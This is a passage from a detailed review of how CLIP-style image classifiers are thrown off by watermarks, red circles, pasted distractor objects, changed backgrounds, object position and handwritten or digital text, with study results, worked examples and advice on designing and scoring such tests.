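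Each watermarked photograph has a clean twin, which let Zaigrajew and colleagues check whether the word moves image embeddings in a consistent direction. From 500 pairs they estimated a vector *v* of length 1 for the watermark. They then removed that direction from each image embedding *h*:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Next they measured how much of the lost accuracy was still missing:

remaining loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy on watermarked images after removal) / (clean accuracy − accuracy on watermarked images before removal)

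A value of 0 means full recovery, and 1 means no improvement. With SigLIP, the best method took *v* from the main direction of the differences between the twins. It left 0.04 of the loss for "husky" on cats and 0.15 for "church" on goldfish, so most of the damage in these two cases lay along one direction. A vector from a linear classifier detected the watermarks much better but left 0.39 and 0.69 of the loss, so the best direction for detecting a watermark is not necessarily the one that causes the damage.

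### A red circle

Some marks change which part of an image CLIP responds to. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) drew a thin red circle around one point on an animal at a time, such as its right ear. They then used CLIP to compare each circled image with the names of the parts and match every name to a point.

On photographs of birds, CLIP put 58.2% of the names in the right place with a circle drawn around each point. Cropping the image around each point instead gave 25.5%, and guessing would give 8.2%. The circle also did better than cropping for all six kinds of animal in a second dataset. One likely reason is that a circle leaves the surroundings visible, and an ear is easier to recognise on a whole head.

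Shtedritski and colleagues think CLIP, which nobody trained to follow circles, learned to do so from web images in which a circle marks the thing the caption describes. They could not search OpenAI's training data, but they found rare examples in a smaller public collection. Only the larger CLIP models responded reliably, and a red circle worked better than the boxes, arrows and other circles the researchers tried. The circle's effect, like the carton watermark's, comes from learned co-occurrence, but the circle appears with captions about whatever is inside it rather than with one class.

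News outlets often use a red circle to mark a criminal or a missing person, and Shtedritski and colleagues found that drawing one on a photograph made CLIP more likely to describe a person in it as a criminal or as missing.

These experiments did not measure ImageNet accuracy, but they suggest that a red circle could change CLIP's ImageNet prediction without adding text or hiding the target. In a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle, the circle should favour the label of the object it surrounds. Circling each object in turn would show whether the circle's position matters or whether a red circle anywhere disrupts the prediction.

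## Placing an unrelated object beside the target

If a photograph shows a dog and a bicycle, "bicycle" correctly describes part of it, and counts as an error on ImageNet only because the photograph's one label is for the dog. Researchers can measure how often a second object replaces the first in CLIP's prediction by adding the second object to photographs that CLIP has already classified without it. Photographs that already contain several objects are less useful for this because there is no version of the same scene with one object missing.

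### Building the test

The test starts with a photograph of one ImageNet class and a distractor from another class that doesn't appear in the photograph. CLIP should be able to recognise the distractor when it is shown alone at the size used in the test, or the model will seem more robust than it is. CLIP recognises some objects much more reliably than others. *The devil is in the object boundary* (2024) reports that CLIP recognised cats and dogs more than 90% of the time but people less than 20% of the time in crops from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 categories of object.

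The distractor should take up a fixed share of the photograph, ideally with several sizes tested in separate runs. Placing it in a corner or along an edge usually leaves the target uncovered. *RECAP* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, describes pasting a 40-by-40-pixel icon into a random corner. With CLIP, the usual crop to a square could remove such an icon. A photograph 640 pixels wide and 480 high loses 80 pixels on the left and right, so the whole icon would be cut off.

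Researchers need to control the added object's salience separately from its similarity in meaning to the target. An object is salient if it stands out from its surroundings in colour, brightness or the direction of its edges, as a red bicycle does on a lawn. An object that is hard to notice can still suggest a label closely related to the target's, as a wolf beside a husky may.

Even a well-placed distractor covers some background that may have helped CLIP identify the target. As in the tests with written words, a neutral patch of equal area in the same place shows how much of the drop comes from covering the background. The patch should not have the object's outline, because a grey silhouette of a bicycle still looks like a bicycle.

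Some layouts keep the distractor from covering the target but make the target smaller. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes adding a blank area to the right of a mathematical diagram and placing distractors only there. For CLIP, the enlarged picture would have to be scaled down to fit the same input size. If the new canvas is twice as wide and twice as high as the photograph, a target that covered 80 of the image encoder's 196 patches covers only 20. The smaller size could change the label even without a distractor, since *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) reports that some images need zooming in to be classified correctly and others need zooming out. A researcher who shrinks the target therefore needs another control, with the target at its new size and the added space left empty.

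A rectangle with sharp borders can also make a photograph look like a collage or a web page, which might favour the ImageNet class "web site" whatever the rectangle shows. The neutral patch controls for this only if its borders are equally sharp. An image generator can blend the object into the scene, but it may alter the target. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors* checked its generated images for missing or covered targets, wrong objects and text that revealed the class, and had to regenerate only 367 of 48,600.

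### Pictures pasted onto COCO photographs

Opiełka, Loke and Scholte (2024), in *Saliency Suppressed, Semantics Surfaced*, ran a similar test on 1,150 COCO photographs. They pasted a second photograph onto each one, scaled down to cover 10% of the area and placed at a random position along the edge. The distractor therefore had its own background and borders.

The researchers chose the pasted pictures by their salience and by how close their meaning was to the target's. To measure salience, they compared maps of the most eye-catching regions before and after pasting, for a sample of 1,000 pairs of photographs. A pasted picture counted as salient if its change to the map was among the largest 5% in the sample, and as non-salient if it was among the smallest 5%. To measure closeness in meaning, they compared human-written captions of the two photographs. Similar pictures came from the closest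 1% of pairs and unrelated ones from the most distant 1%. The control was a non-salient picture with a similar meaning.

CLIP chose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Opiełka and colleagues matched these labels to COCO's categories and measured top-5 accuracy, so an answer was correct if any of the five most probable labels matched any object category in the original photograph. The last four columns give the change in percentage points:

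| Image encoder | Training | Clean top-5 accuracy | Control | Salient, similar | Non-salient, unrelated | Salient, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 43.7% | −1.4 | −0.5 | −5.7 | −5.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 42.5% | −0.3 | −0.2 | −1.9 | −1.7 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 41.8% | ±1.1 | ±0.4 | −1.5 | −3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 41.9% | ±0.7 | ±0.3 | −2.6 | −1.1 |

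(The ± sign marks four small changes whose direction is unclear.)

Adding an unrelated picture lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 5.7 percentage points, or about 66 of the 1,150 photographs, whether or not the picture was salient. The network with the same design trained on ImageNet's labels lost about a third as much. The ResNet results are harder to interpret, because the CLIP version lost less than the ImageNet version when the picture was non-salient and more when it was salient. These differences were about 13 and 26 photographs, so the evidence that CLIP training increases sensitivity to unrelated objects comes mainly from the vision transformer.

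The control picture lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by only 1.4 points, which suggests that covering part of the photograph explains little of the 5.7-point drop. But because the control picture has a similar meaning to the photograph, it may show the same kind of object (in one example, both show elephants) and so help the model reach the right answer. A grey patch might have lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points, in which case the unrelated content would explain less than 4.3 points of the drop.

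Opiełka and colleagues warn that their method may understate the effect of salience. Heat maps showed that the networks responded more to a salient picture than to a control picture, but the answer could stay correct because the two photographs had similar content. This caveat doesn't apply to the unrelated pictures, where salience made no difference to CLIP's ViT-B/16.

The difference between the two vision transformers may not come from captions either, because CLIP also learned from hundreds of times as many images. As a partial check, the researchers examined a ResNet-50 trained by another method on 940 million images. Its internal representations did not fully reproduce the pattern found in CLIP's ResNet-50, so a larger training set alone probably can't explain it.

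No published study seems to have inserted unrelated objects into ImageNet photographs and had CLIP choose among all 1,000 labels. The COCO test has the right list of labels, but it can't show how often a second object would change an ImageNet answer. It uses top-5 scoring, so the distractor's label can move into first place without causing an error, as long as a correct label stays in the top five. COCO photographs also often show several categories, so the model can miss the main object and still be scored as correct. The accuracy figures don't show how many of the new errors were labels for something in the pasted picture.

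The 5.7 points are also not directly comparable with the effect of written words. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lost 36.7 points on ImageNet-Atr, also with 1,000 candidate labels, but that figure measures a drop in top-1 accuracy on different photographs, with words from easily confused classes. A fair comparison would use two copies of the same ImageNet photograph, with a bicycle pasted onto one and the word "bicycle" written over an equal area of the other.

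### Large and small objects

Abbasi, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP Under the Microscope*, built whole scenes in Blender, a 3D graphics program, instead of pasting objects in. Their ComCO dataset has about 190,000 images, each showing two to five objects from a list of 72. One object in each test scene is larger than the others, and its position varies. They didn't use an image generator because many generators contain CLIP and could bring its biases into the test.

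In their main test of the image encoder, they compared the embedding of each scene with the embeddings of pictures that showed one object alone. They then recorded whether the closest picture showed the large object or a small one. The supplement to *CLIP Under the Microscope* gives these results for two of OpenAI's models:

| Objects in the scene | Large object's share if size had no effect | Large object's share, ViT-L/14 | Large object's share, ViT-B/32 |
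|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 83.7% | 86.9% |
| 3 | 33% | 74.2% | 80.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 67.9% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models choose the large object far more often than they would if size had no effect. However, the shares for each model add up to 100%, so they probably leave out scenes whose closest picture showed an object not in the scene. Some also seem to come from very few scenes. The main paper gives slightly different results for four objects, with OpenAI's model choosing the large object 65.22% of the time and the small ones 17.39%, 8.70% and 8.70%. These percentages match 15, 4, 2 and 2 scenes out of 23. For five objects, one model's results are split evenly between the large object and one small object, which could come from two scenes. The results for two and three objects seem to come from larger samples, so they are more reliable.

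The image embedding contains some information about the small object. In a separate test, Abbasi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify each object from the embedding of the whole scene. With two objects and OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the classifiers identified the large object 99.8% of the time and the small one 41.3% of the time, compared with about 1.4% for guessing among 72 objects. Because the classifiers were trained on these scenes, the 41.3% doesn't show how often zero-shot CLIP would give the small object's name.

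Their test closest to zero-shot classification used COCO photographs and the names of COCO's object categories. OpenAI's model matched the photograph to the name of the largest object in 51.5% of cases, and to the names of the three smaller ones in 24.9%, 13.7% and 10.0%. The five other models matched it to the largest object's name in 44.7% to 49.0% of cases. The effect is weaker than in ComCO, and size may not explain all of it, because the largest object in an ordinary photograph is often also the one the photographer focused on.

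Individual cases show that other properties of an object can matter too. In an example from *The devil is in the object boundary*, CLIP scored "cat" higher than "car" for a crop around a car with a cat sitting on it. By contrast, in an example from *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026), CLIP responded strongly to a motorcycle but barely to the person in the same photograph. An insertion test should therefore use many pairs of objects and test each pair both ways, with each object as the large target and as the small distractor.

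Abbasi and colleagues think large objects dominate because they cover more patches, which gives them more influence on the class token. In 8,000 scenes with one large and two small objects, they added up the attention weight that the class token gave to each object's patches, and the large object received the most. But this sum would favour the large object even if every patch had the same weight. If the large object covered 40 patches and each small one covered 10, for example, the large object would receive two thirds of the total. The measurement fits their explanation but doesn't show that CLIP gives extra weight to each patch of a large object.

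The paper also reports a much larger effect from changing the order of the objects in the captions. OpenAI's model chose the correct caption for 99.6% of ComCO scenes in one test and 52.2% in another that used the same images but listed the objects in a different order. Because the images did not change, this difference does not measure the effect of adding a distractor to an image.

### Objects away from the middle

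Photographers often put their subject in the middle, so an inserted distractor usually ends up near an edge. If CLIP gives less weight to the edges, tests like those of Opiełka and colleagues will underestimate the effect of a distractor nearer the centre.

Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, tested the effect of position with 418 photographs from the What'sUp dataset. Each shows an object on, under or beside a table or chair. They counted the object as central in the 105 photographs where it was on the furniture, and as off-centre in the other 313. CLIP had to choose among four answers: the object, the furniture, both together (the correct answer) and a wrong answer of similar length.

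All 17 models were less accurate on the off-centre photographs. Accuracy fell least for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, from 94.2% to 76.7%, and most for a version of EVA-02, another CLIP-style model, from 89.5% to 33.5%. An OpenCLIP model scored 10.5% on the off-centre photographs, below the 25% expected from random guessing, so it must have consistently favoured one or more of the wrong answers.

These gaps of 17.5 to 56 points reflect more than position. An object under a chair may be partly hidden, and captions may mention a cup on a table more often than a cup beside one. Leaving out the photographs with objects under furniture barely changed the gaps for the four models the researchers checked. But the correct answer also had to name two things, rather than one as in ImageNet classification.

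For a cleaner test, Chew and colleagues placed small pictures from three classification datasets on textured backgrounds. They put each picture once in the middle of a seven-by-seven grid and once in the outer ring, at the same size. At the smallest size, the average results were:

| Model | Middle | Outer ring | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 19.1% | 15.7% | 3.4 |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 4.5 |
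| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 17.2% | 15.1% | 2.1 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 35.2% | 31.4% | 3.8 |

Moving the picture to the edge lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4.5 points when its size was fixed and there was no second object. Position may matter more when another object occupies the middle, as the furniture does in What'sUp, but neither test isolates that combination. A direct test would swap the positions of a target and a distractor of equal size.

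Wu and Albreiki (2025) found evidence of the opposite in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*. They divided each image into seven segments, kept one and moved it to different positions, filling the rest of the image with a plain colour. CLIP did better at zero-shot ImageNet classification when the segment was at the beginning or end of the image than when it was in the middle. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels showed no clear preference, so training on captions may create or strengthen the effect.

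The two studies are hard to reconcile. CLIP may respond differently to a segment of a photograph on a plain background than to a complete object on a textured one. Image resolution and patch size matter too. When Wu and Albreiki used CLIP to find the matching captions for COCO images, the results for ViT-B/32 varied with position about twice as much as those for ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches. We therefore can't assume that a distractor has less effect at the edge for every model and layout.

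Chew and colleagues argue that the loss occurs when the class token combines information from the patches. In their examples, the class token gave most of its attention to the middle of the image, while other positions still responded to objects near the edge. They also broke image embeddings down into weighted combinations of words. "Dog" was among the words with the largest weights when a dog was in the middle of the image, but not when it was at the edge. The method sets small weights to zero, so a missing word may reflect a weaker signal rather than a complete loss.

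They tried two corrections that need no retraining. One used a separate object detector to draw red boxes around the objects, much like the red circles Shtedritski and colleagues drew. This raised average off-centre accuracy on What'sUp by 7.7 points, though individual models ranged from a 10.1-point loss to a 40.0-point gain. On the grid images, it lowered average accuracy in the outer ring from 22.1% to 19.8%.

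The other correction changes the last layer of the image encoder. It sets the class token's attention to itself to zero and rescales its attention to the patches so that the weights again add up to 1. If the original weight of patch *j* is *A_j*, and there are *N* patches, its new weight is

A_j / (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_N)

This makes the class token rely more on the patches but keeps the ratio of central to outer weight the same. If the central patches had a total weight of 0.4 and the outer ones 0.1, the new totals are 0.8 and 0.2. Across the four models tested, off-centre accuracy on What'sUp rose by an average of 8.9 points, but most of this came from OpenAI's and OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 models, and central accuracy rose as well. On the grid images, accuracy rose by about half a point in both positions, and the average gap between them only fell from 3.45 to 3.43 points.

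## ImageNet photographs that already contain several objects

Many unedited ImageNet photographs show more than one object. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) describes a photograph labeled only "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both ImageNet categories. If CLIP answers "barn", its answer is true but counts as an error. Researchers have to separate such answers from real mistakes before they can measure how often distractors mislead CLIP on ordinary photographs.

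### Photographs with several correct labels

One solution is to list every ImageNet class that a photograph shows and accept any of them as correct. The best-known list is ReaL ("Reassessed Labels"), which *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced for the validation set. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), ReaL kept a photograph's original label if six image classifiers all agreed with it, and five human annotators reviewed the remaining photographs.

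In ReaL, 14.9% of the photographs have several labels. This figure is probably too low, because a photograph of a desk with a small monitor would have skipped human review if all six classifiers chose "desk". *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), whose annotators aimed to label every class in each photograph, reports several labels for 33.3%. It gives figures of 11.0%, 18.3% and 21.6% for three other re-annotations. Some of these photographs contain only one object with two valid names, such as a portable computer that fits both "laptop" and "notebook".

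Even a multi-label list can miss correct answers. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes an earlier study that examined the errors models still made on ReaL's multi-label photographs and found that nearly half of these apparent errors were valid alternative labels.

The original labels are imperfect enough that some models are now more accurate. *Are we done with ImageNet?* scored the original labels against ReaL as if they were a model's predictions, and recent models matched ReaL more often than the original labels did. *Flaws of ImageNet* also reports groups of duplicate photographs in which each copy has a different label. A model gives identical pictures the same label, so it can get at most one copy in each group right.

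Single labels may also put zero-shot CLIP at a disadvantage against classifiers trained on ImageNet. If training photographs that show both a desk and a monitor are usually labelled "desk", a classifier can learn to predict "desk" whenever it detects both. Zero-shot CLIP has no labelled examples from which to learn this pattern.

### Results on ImageNet-X

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2023) compares many models on ImageNet-X, which annotates the ImageNet validation photographs with 16 factors such as pose, background and size. Three of the factors concern other objects or people that may cause difficulty: "multiple objects", "object blocking" and "person blocking". The last two apply when an object or a person hides part of the target.

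The comparison included 51 zero-shot CLIP models and 127 ImageNet models without language-image training. A more accurate model usually does better on any group of photographs, so Tu and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on a factor with the accuracy expected from its overall accuracy. For example, if most models with 70% overall accuracy score 60% on a factor, one of them that scores 65% is 5 points better than expected.

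CLIP models tended to do better than expected on all three factors, compared with the other ImageNet models. The supplement to *A Closer Look* shows these results only as points on a graph, so the size of the advantage is unclear. It also gives the number of photographs for each factor:

| Factor | Photographs |
|---|---|
| Multiple objects | 40 |
| Object blocking | 78 |
| Person blocking | 61 |
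| Partial view | 678 |
| Smaller | 1,473 |
| Background | 15,441 |
| Pose | 16,080 |

With only 40 photographs, a difference of two pictures would produce an advantage of 5 percentage points. Testing 51 CLIP models doesn't solve this problem, because they all classified the same 40 photographs. Tu and colleagues left the three factors out of their main analysis, which covers only factors with more than 150 photographs.

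The 40 photographs are also a tiny fraction of the photographs that show several objects. The counts for the 16 factors add up to almost exactly the total number of photographs, so each photograph seems to be listed under only one factor. A picture of a desk and a monitor could therefore be under "background" or "pose" instead.

The results for larger groups are mixed. CLIP models did better than expected on photographs in the "smaller" group but worse on those in the "partial view" group, where part of the target is hidden or outside the picture. The second result weakens the evidence that they have an advantage on blocked objects. ImageNet-X adds factors but no extra correct labels, so naming a second object still counts as an error.

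The models tested date from 2023 or earlier, and all the CLIP models came from OpenAI or the OpenCLIP collection. Newer models such as SigLIP 2 could behave differently.

### Finding the part of the picture behind an error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked for the part of each photograph that led CLIP to its answer. Their method groups the image encoder's patches into seven clusters by the similarity of their vectors. The patches showing a bucket, for instance, may form one cluster. The method then blocks the encoder from using each cluster in turn and measures how far the image's cosine similarity to the predicted class falls.

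To block a cluster, the method sets the attention scores for its patches to minus infinity. The softmax function turns these scores into weights of zero, so the class token receives nothing from those patches. If the original cosine is *s* and the cosine without cluster *k* is *s_k*, the cluster's importance is

w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ_j (s − s_j)

where the sum runs over all seven clusters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking the bucket lowers the cosine with "bucket" by 0.06, and that the drops for the other clusters add up to 0.02. The bucket's importance is then 0.06 / 0.08, or 75%.

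The researchers tested the method by replacing the pixels it ranked most important with noise, a few at a time. CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with any other method they compared, so the highlighted regions affect its answers.

They then used a segmentation program to separate foreground from background and checked which overlapped more with the important regions. If the background did, they counted the error as background-driven. For foreground-driven errors, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the names of the correct and predicted classes and asked whether the two classes look alike. If it answered yes, they counted the error as a fine-grained confusion, such as classifying a chimpanzee as a siamang, another kind of ape.

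Of the errors CLIP's ViT-B/16 made on ImageNet, 9.1% were background-driven, 46.6% were fine-grained confusions, and the remaining 44.3% were foreground-driven errors between classes that do not look alike. The important region was a bucket in one example and a squirrel in another, instead of the target. Both count as foreground because the researchers had the segmentation program include all foreground objects.

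This 44.3% should include most errors caused by distractor objects, but also many answers that correctly name a second object. If CLIP answered "bucket" in the first example, it named an object that was in the picture. Agarwal and colleagues did not compare the errors with a multi-label list, so the figure does not measure how often distractors cause real mistakes. It also leaves out some errors caused by distractors. If a photograph shows two breeds of dog and CLIP names the wrong one, the error counts as a fine-grained confusion.

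### Changing the background

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark called COVAR to test the effect of the background directly. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. CLIP then classified the resulting 33,000 pictures, choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

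The accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. It hardly changed for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels. In one ordinary photograph, CLIP identified a water ouzel, a bird that lives beside streams, mainly from the surrounding water.

For some backgrounds, CLIP predicted objects associated with the background. When the background was railway tracks, the most common predictions were "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car", the last two of which are not among the 33 classes.

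The editing itself may explain part of the drop. In the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, 41 people gave the edited pictures an average rating of 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the main object. But people might not notice a small change to a bird's markings that matters for classification. Editing the pictures while keeping the same kind of background would be a useful control.

Even with new backgrounds, only 15.6% of the model's errors were background-driven. It classified 52.2% of the pictures correctly, so background-driven errors affected about 7 in every 100 pictures. They probably affected about 2 in 100 of the original photographs, if the 9.1% for ImageNet as a whole also holds for these 33 classes. Background-driven errors would then account for only about 5 points of the 23.8-point drop in accuracy. Much of the rest could come from losing a familiar background that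 had helped CLIP recognise the object, which can lower accuracy even if the new background doesn't suggest a particular label.

The researchers also made the objects smaller by extending the pictures around them. The next table compares the pictures with new backgrounds to these extended versions:

| Model | Accuracy, new background | Background-driven share of errors | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven share of errors |
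|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 28.3% | 30.1% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 20.3% | 36.4% | 39.3% |
| ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B, 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

Making the object smaller lowered every model's accuracy by at least 25 points and increased the share of errors caused by the background. In one example, CLIP recognised an African elephant on a railway track but classified the image as a freight car when the elephant was made smaller.

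The share of errors that are background-driven is hard to compare between models because it also depends on how many other errors a model makes. With smaller objects, SigLIP 2 has a higher share than OpenAI's ViT-B/16, but it makes fewer errors overall, and both models make a background-driven error on about 25% of pictures.

### Familiar and unfamiliar neighbours

A second object can help CLIP recognise the target if the two often appear together. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared COCO photographs in which an object appears with its usual neighbours to photographs in which it appears with unusual ones. They decided which neighbours were usual by calculating

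NPMI(a, b) = ln[p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))] / −ln p(a, b)

for each pair of categories. Here *p(a)* is the share of training photographs that show category *a*, and *p(a, b)* is the share that show both. The result is positive if the two appear together more often than chance would predict and negative if they do so less often. It ranges from −1 to 1.

In an invented example, 200 of 100,000 photographs show a toaster, 1,000 show a microwave and 100 show both. Only two would be expected to show both by chance, and the value is about 0.57. If 12,000 of the photographs show a car and six show both a car and a toaster, compared with 24 expected by chance, the value is about −0.14. For each category, Gairola and colleagues treated roughly the fifth of its partners with the highest values as usual and the fifth with the lowest as unusual. They left out photographs that contained both usual and unusual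 partners.

CLIP's performance was measured by mean average precision. For each category, CLIP ranks the photographs by how well they match the category's name, and the score is 100% if every photograph that shows the category ranks above all those that don't. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 9.5 points higher with usual neighbours than with unusual ones. For an OpenCLIP model of the same size, trained on LAION-2B, the gap was 11.0 points.

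The two groups contain different photographs, 465 with usual neighbours and 389 with unusual ones, so they may differ in other ways. For example, a toaster may be easier to see in a kitchen than in a car. To control more of the scene, Gairola and colleagues generated 5,523 images with chosen combinations of objects. The average gap was 10.8 points for OpenAI's model and 14.7 for OpenCLIP's, and it grew as they added neighbours. The gap was smaller for larger OpenCLIP models, falling from 16.5 points for ViT-B/32 to 11.0 for ViT-H/14.

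A model can do better with usual neighbours than with unusual ones either because the usual ones help or because the unusual ones hurt. Comparing both cases with an object on its own would show which, and the paper gives detailed results of this kind for DINOv3, a newer version of DINOv2. After training on COCO's labels, DINOv3 had an F1 score, which accounts for both missed objects and false detections, of about 91% on pictures of a single object. The score was still 91.0% with one usual neighbour but fell to 79.2% with one unusual neighbour and to 48.0% with four. Unusual neighbours therefore caused most of the gap, at least for this model.

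F1 covers every object in the picture, so part of that fall could come from missing objects other than the main one. A smaller test on an early version of the benchmark scored only the main object. DINOv3 found it in 98.0% of pictures where it was the only object, but in 67.0% of those where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO's training photographs. Human viewers found it in 98.3% and 97.3%, respectively.

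CLIP did not train on COCO's labels, so these effects could be smaller or larger for it. If unusual neighbours also harm CLIP's accuracy, an unrelated distractor could do so both by making CLIP more likely to predict the distractor's label and by making the target's surroundings less familiar. This would fit the results of Opiełka and colleagues, who pasted pictures onto COCO photographs and found that unrelated pictures lowered accuracy more than similar ones.

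### Checking whether an object caused an error

None of these studies removes a neighbouring object from an ImageNet photograph to see whether CLIP then gives the correct label. Researchers can do this for individual errors, but they should first check whether CLIP's answer is also correct. If CLIP answers "monitor" for a photograph labelled "desk", they should check the photograph's ReaL labels and, because those may be incomplete, the photograph itself. If it shows a monitor, they should record the answer separately from real mistakes, though it may still be useful to know whether the monitor led CLIP to that answer.

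The next step is to mask the suspected object and classify the photograph again with the same candidate labels and prompt. Painting over the object is simple, but the colour and outline of the painted area can affect the result. Agarwal and colleagues' method of blocking patches avoids this problem. The main paper describes blocking them in every layer, but its supplement describes blocking them only in the last. Blocking them in every layer is better for this check, because by the last layer other patches may already carry information about the object. Cropping the photograph around the target would also remove the object, but it would make the target larger.

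As a control, researchers should mask an equal area that contains neither object. The result might look like this, with invented cosines:

| Version of the photograph | "Desk" | "Monitor" | CLIP's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.28 | monitor |
| Monitor masked | 0.25 | 0.21 | desk |
| Equal area of wall masked | 0.26 | 0.28 | monitor |

Here the monitor caused the error, because masking it restored the correct label and masking the wall did not. If the label had stayed "monitor", something else in the picture, such as a keyboard, might have led CLIP to choose it, and the researchers could mask that next. Recording the cosines is useful even when the label doesn't change, because they can show that an object contributed to an error without being its only cause.

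Masking the monitor could also change CLIP's answer to a third label, such as "bookcase". The monitor would then have caused the answer "monitor", but CLIP would still not recognise the desk. The desk may be hard to see, or the monitor may also have helped CLIP identify the desk.

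## Scoring the test and comparing models

The size of a reported effect depends partly on how the test is scored. In an invented example, a model labels 700 of 1,000 images correctly, but only 420 after someone writes a wrong class name on each one. It gives the written class as its answer for 300 of the altered images, including 240 that it had labelled correctly before.

The same 1,000 answers give four different figures. The accuracy drop is 28 percentage points (70% minus 42%), which is 40% of the clean accuracy. The targeted success rate is 30% of all images (300 of 1,000), or 34% of the images the model first labelled correctly (240 of 700).

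Measuring the drop in percentage points makes weak models look more robust, because they have fewer correct answers to lose. A model that falls from 50% to 30% loses only 20 points, but that is 40% of its clean accuracy. Reporting accuracy both with and without the unrelated objects or text lets readers calculate the drop either way.

The 30% also includes 60 images that the model got wrong before the text was added. It may have already given some of them the written class, especially if that class is easily confused with the correct one. The 34% leaves out all 60.

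### Two candidate labels or 1,000

In some tests, the model chooses between only two labels, the object's name and the written word. Random guessing is then right 50% of the time, and every wrong answer is the written word. With all 1,000 ImageNet labels, random guessing is right 0.1% of the time, and a wrong answer can be any of the other 999 classes.

In another example with invented cosines, a photograph of an analog clock scores 0.26 for "analog clock", 0.27 for "wall clock" and 0.20 for "cab". CLIP is right if it chooses between "analog clock" and "cab", but wrong if it chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Adding the word "cab" to the image raises the "cab" score to 0.265 and leaves the other two unchanged. The two-label answer is now wrong, while the 1,000-label answer is still "wall clock". The photograph therefore adds to the accuracy drop only in the two-label test.

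For the same images and text vectors, a label that ranks first among 1,000 must also beat any single rival. Accuracy with 1,000 labels therefore can't exceed accuracy with two, and targeted success with 1,000 labels can't exceed the error rate with two. These limits don't determine the size of the drop, so there is no way to convert a two-label drop into an ImageNet one.

### Handwritten notes beside everyday objects

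The largest test with real handwriting, *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026), uses two labels. It contains 1,162 photographs taken in homes, shops and streets, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word on it. Nine people took the photographs with nine different phones. The photographs cover 660 object names and 206 written words, far more than earlier sets of this kind.

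The researchers made two edited copies of each photograph. In the first, they painted over the handwriting in the colour of the note. In the second, they replaced it with the same word in a standard digital font, in the colour of the original ink. The copy with the blank note serves as the clean image, so the note hides the same part of the scene in all three versions. Most of the ImageNet tests lack this blank-patch control.

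The researchers tested 99 CLIP-style models, averaging the text vectors of 32 prompt templates for each label. Compared with the blank notes, handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 points and digital text by 36 points. These averages include about a dozen models that had very little training and were almost unaffected by the words, so a well-trained model usually loses more.

Westerhoff and colleagues also checked whether handwriting and digital text mislead a model on the same photographs. For the models that scored above 90% with blank notes, the average counts were as follows:

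| | Correct with digital text | Wrong with digital text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with handwriting | 648 | 154 |
| Wrong with handwriting | 18 | 341 |

The two kinds of text gave the same result on 989 photographs, or about 85%. If their results were unrelated, they would agree on roughly 53%. In nearly all the disagreements, only the digital text caused an error. Digital text caused an error in 95% of the photographs where handwriting did, but handwriting caused one in only 69% of the photographs where digital text did.

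Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital text is a reliable substitute for handwriting. Digital text does mislead these models on most of the photographs where handwriting does, but it makes the problem look about 12 points worse. This matters for the ImageNet tests because nearly all of them use digital letters.

The gap between scores with handwriting and with digital text varies widely across models. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 60.8% with handwriting and 33.6% with digital text, while the company's largest ResNet scored about 32% with both. ViT-B/32, the smaller model, may have had more trouble reading the handwriting.

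Accuracy also fell as the notes took up more of the picture. Most models scored close to 100% with blank notes, so larger notes probably lowered accuracy because their letters were larger, not because they covered more of the scene.

### Differences between models

The models vary far more with text in the picture than without it. These are some of the two-label results that Westerhoff and colleagues report:

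| Image encoder | Training data | Blank note | Handwriting | Digital text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 97.6% | 39.7% | 20.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% | 52.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp XL | 99.1% | 68.4% | 53.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | DataComp L | 98.2% | 80.1% | 69.5% |
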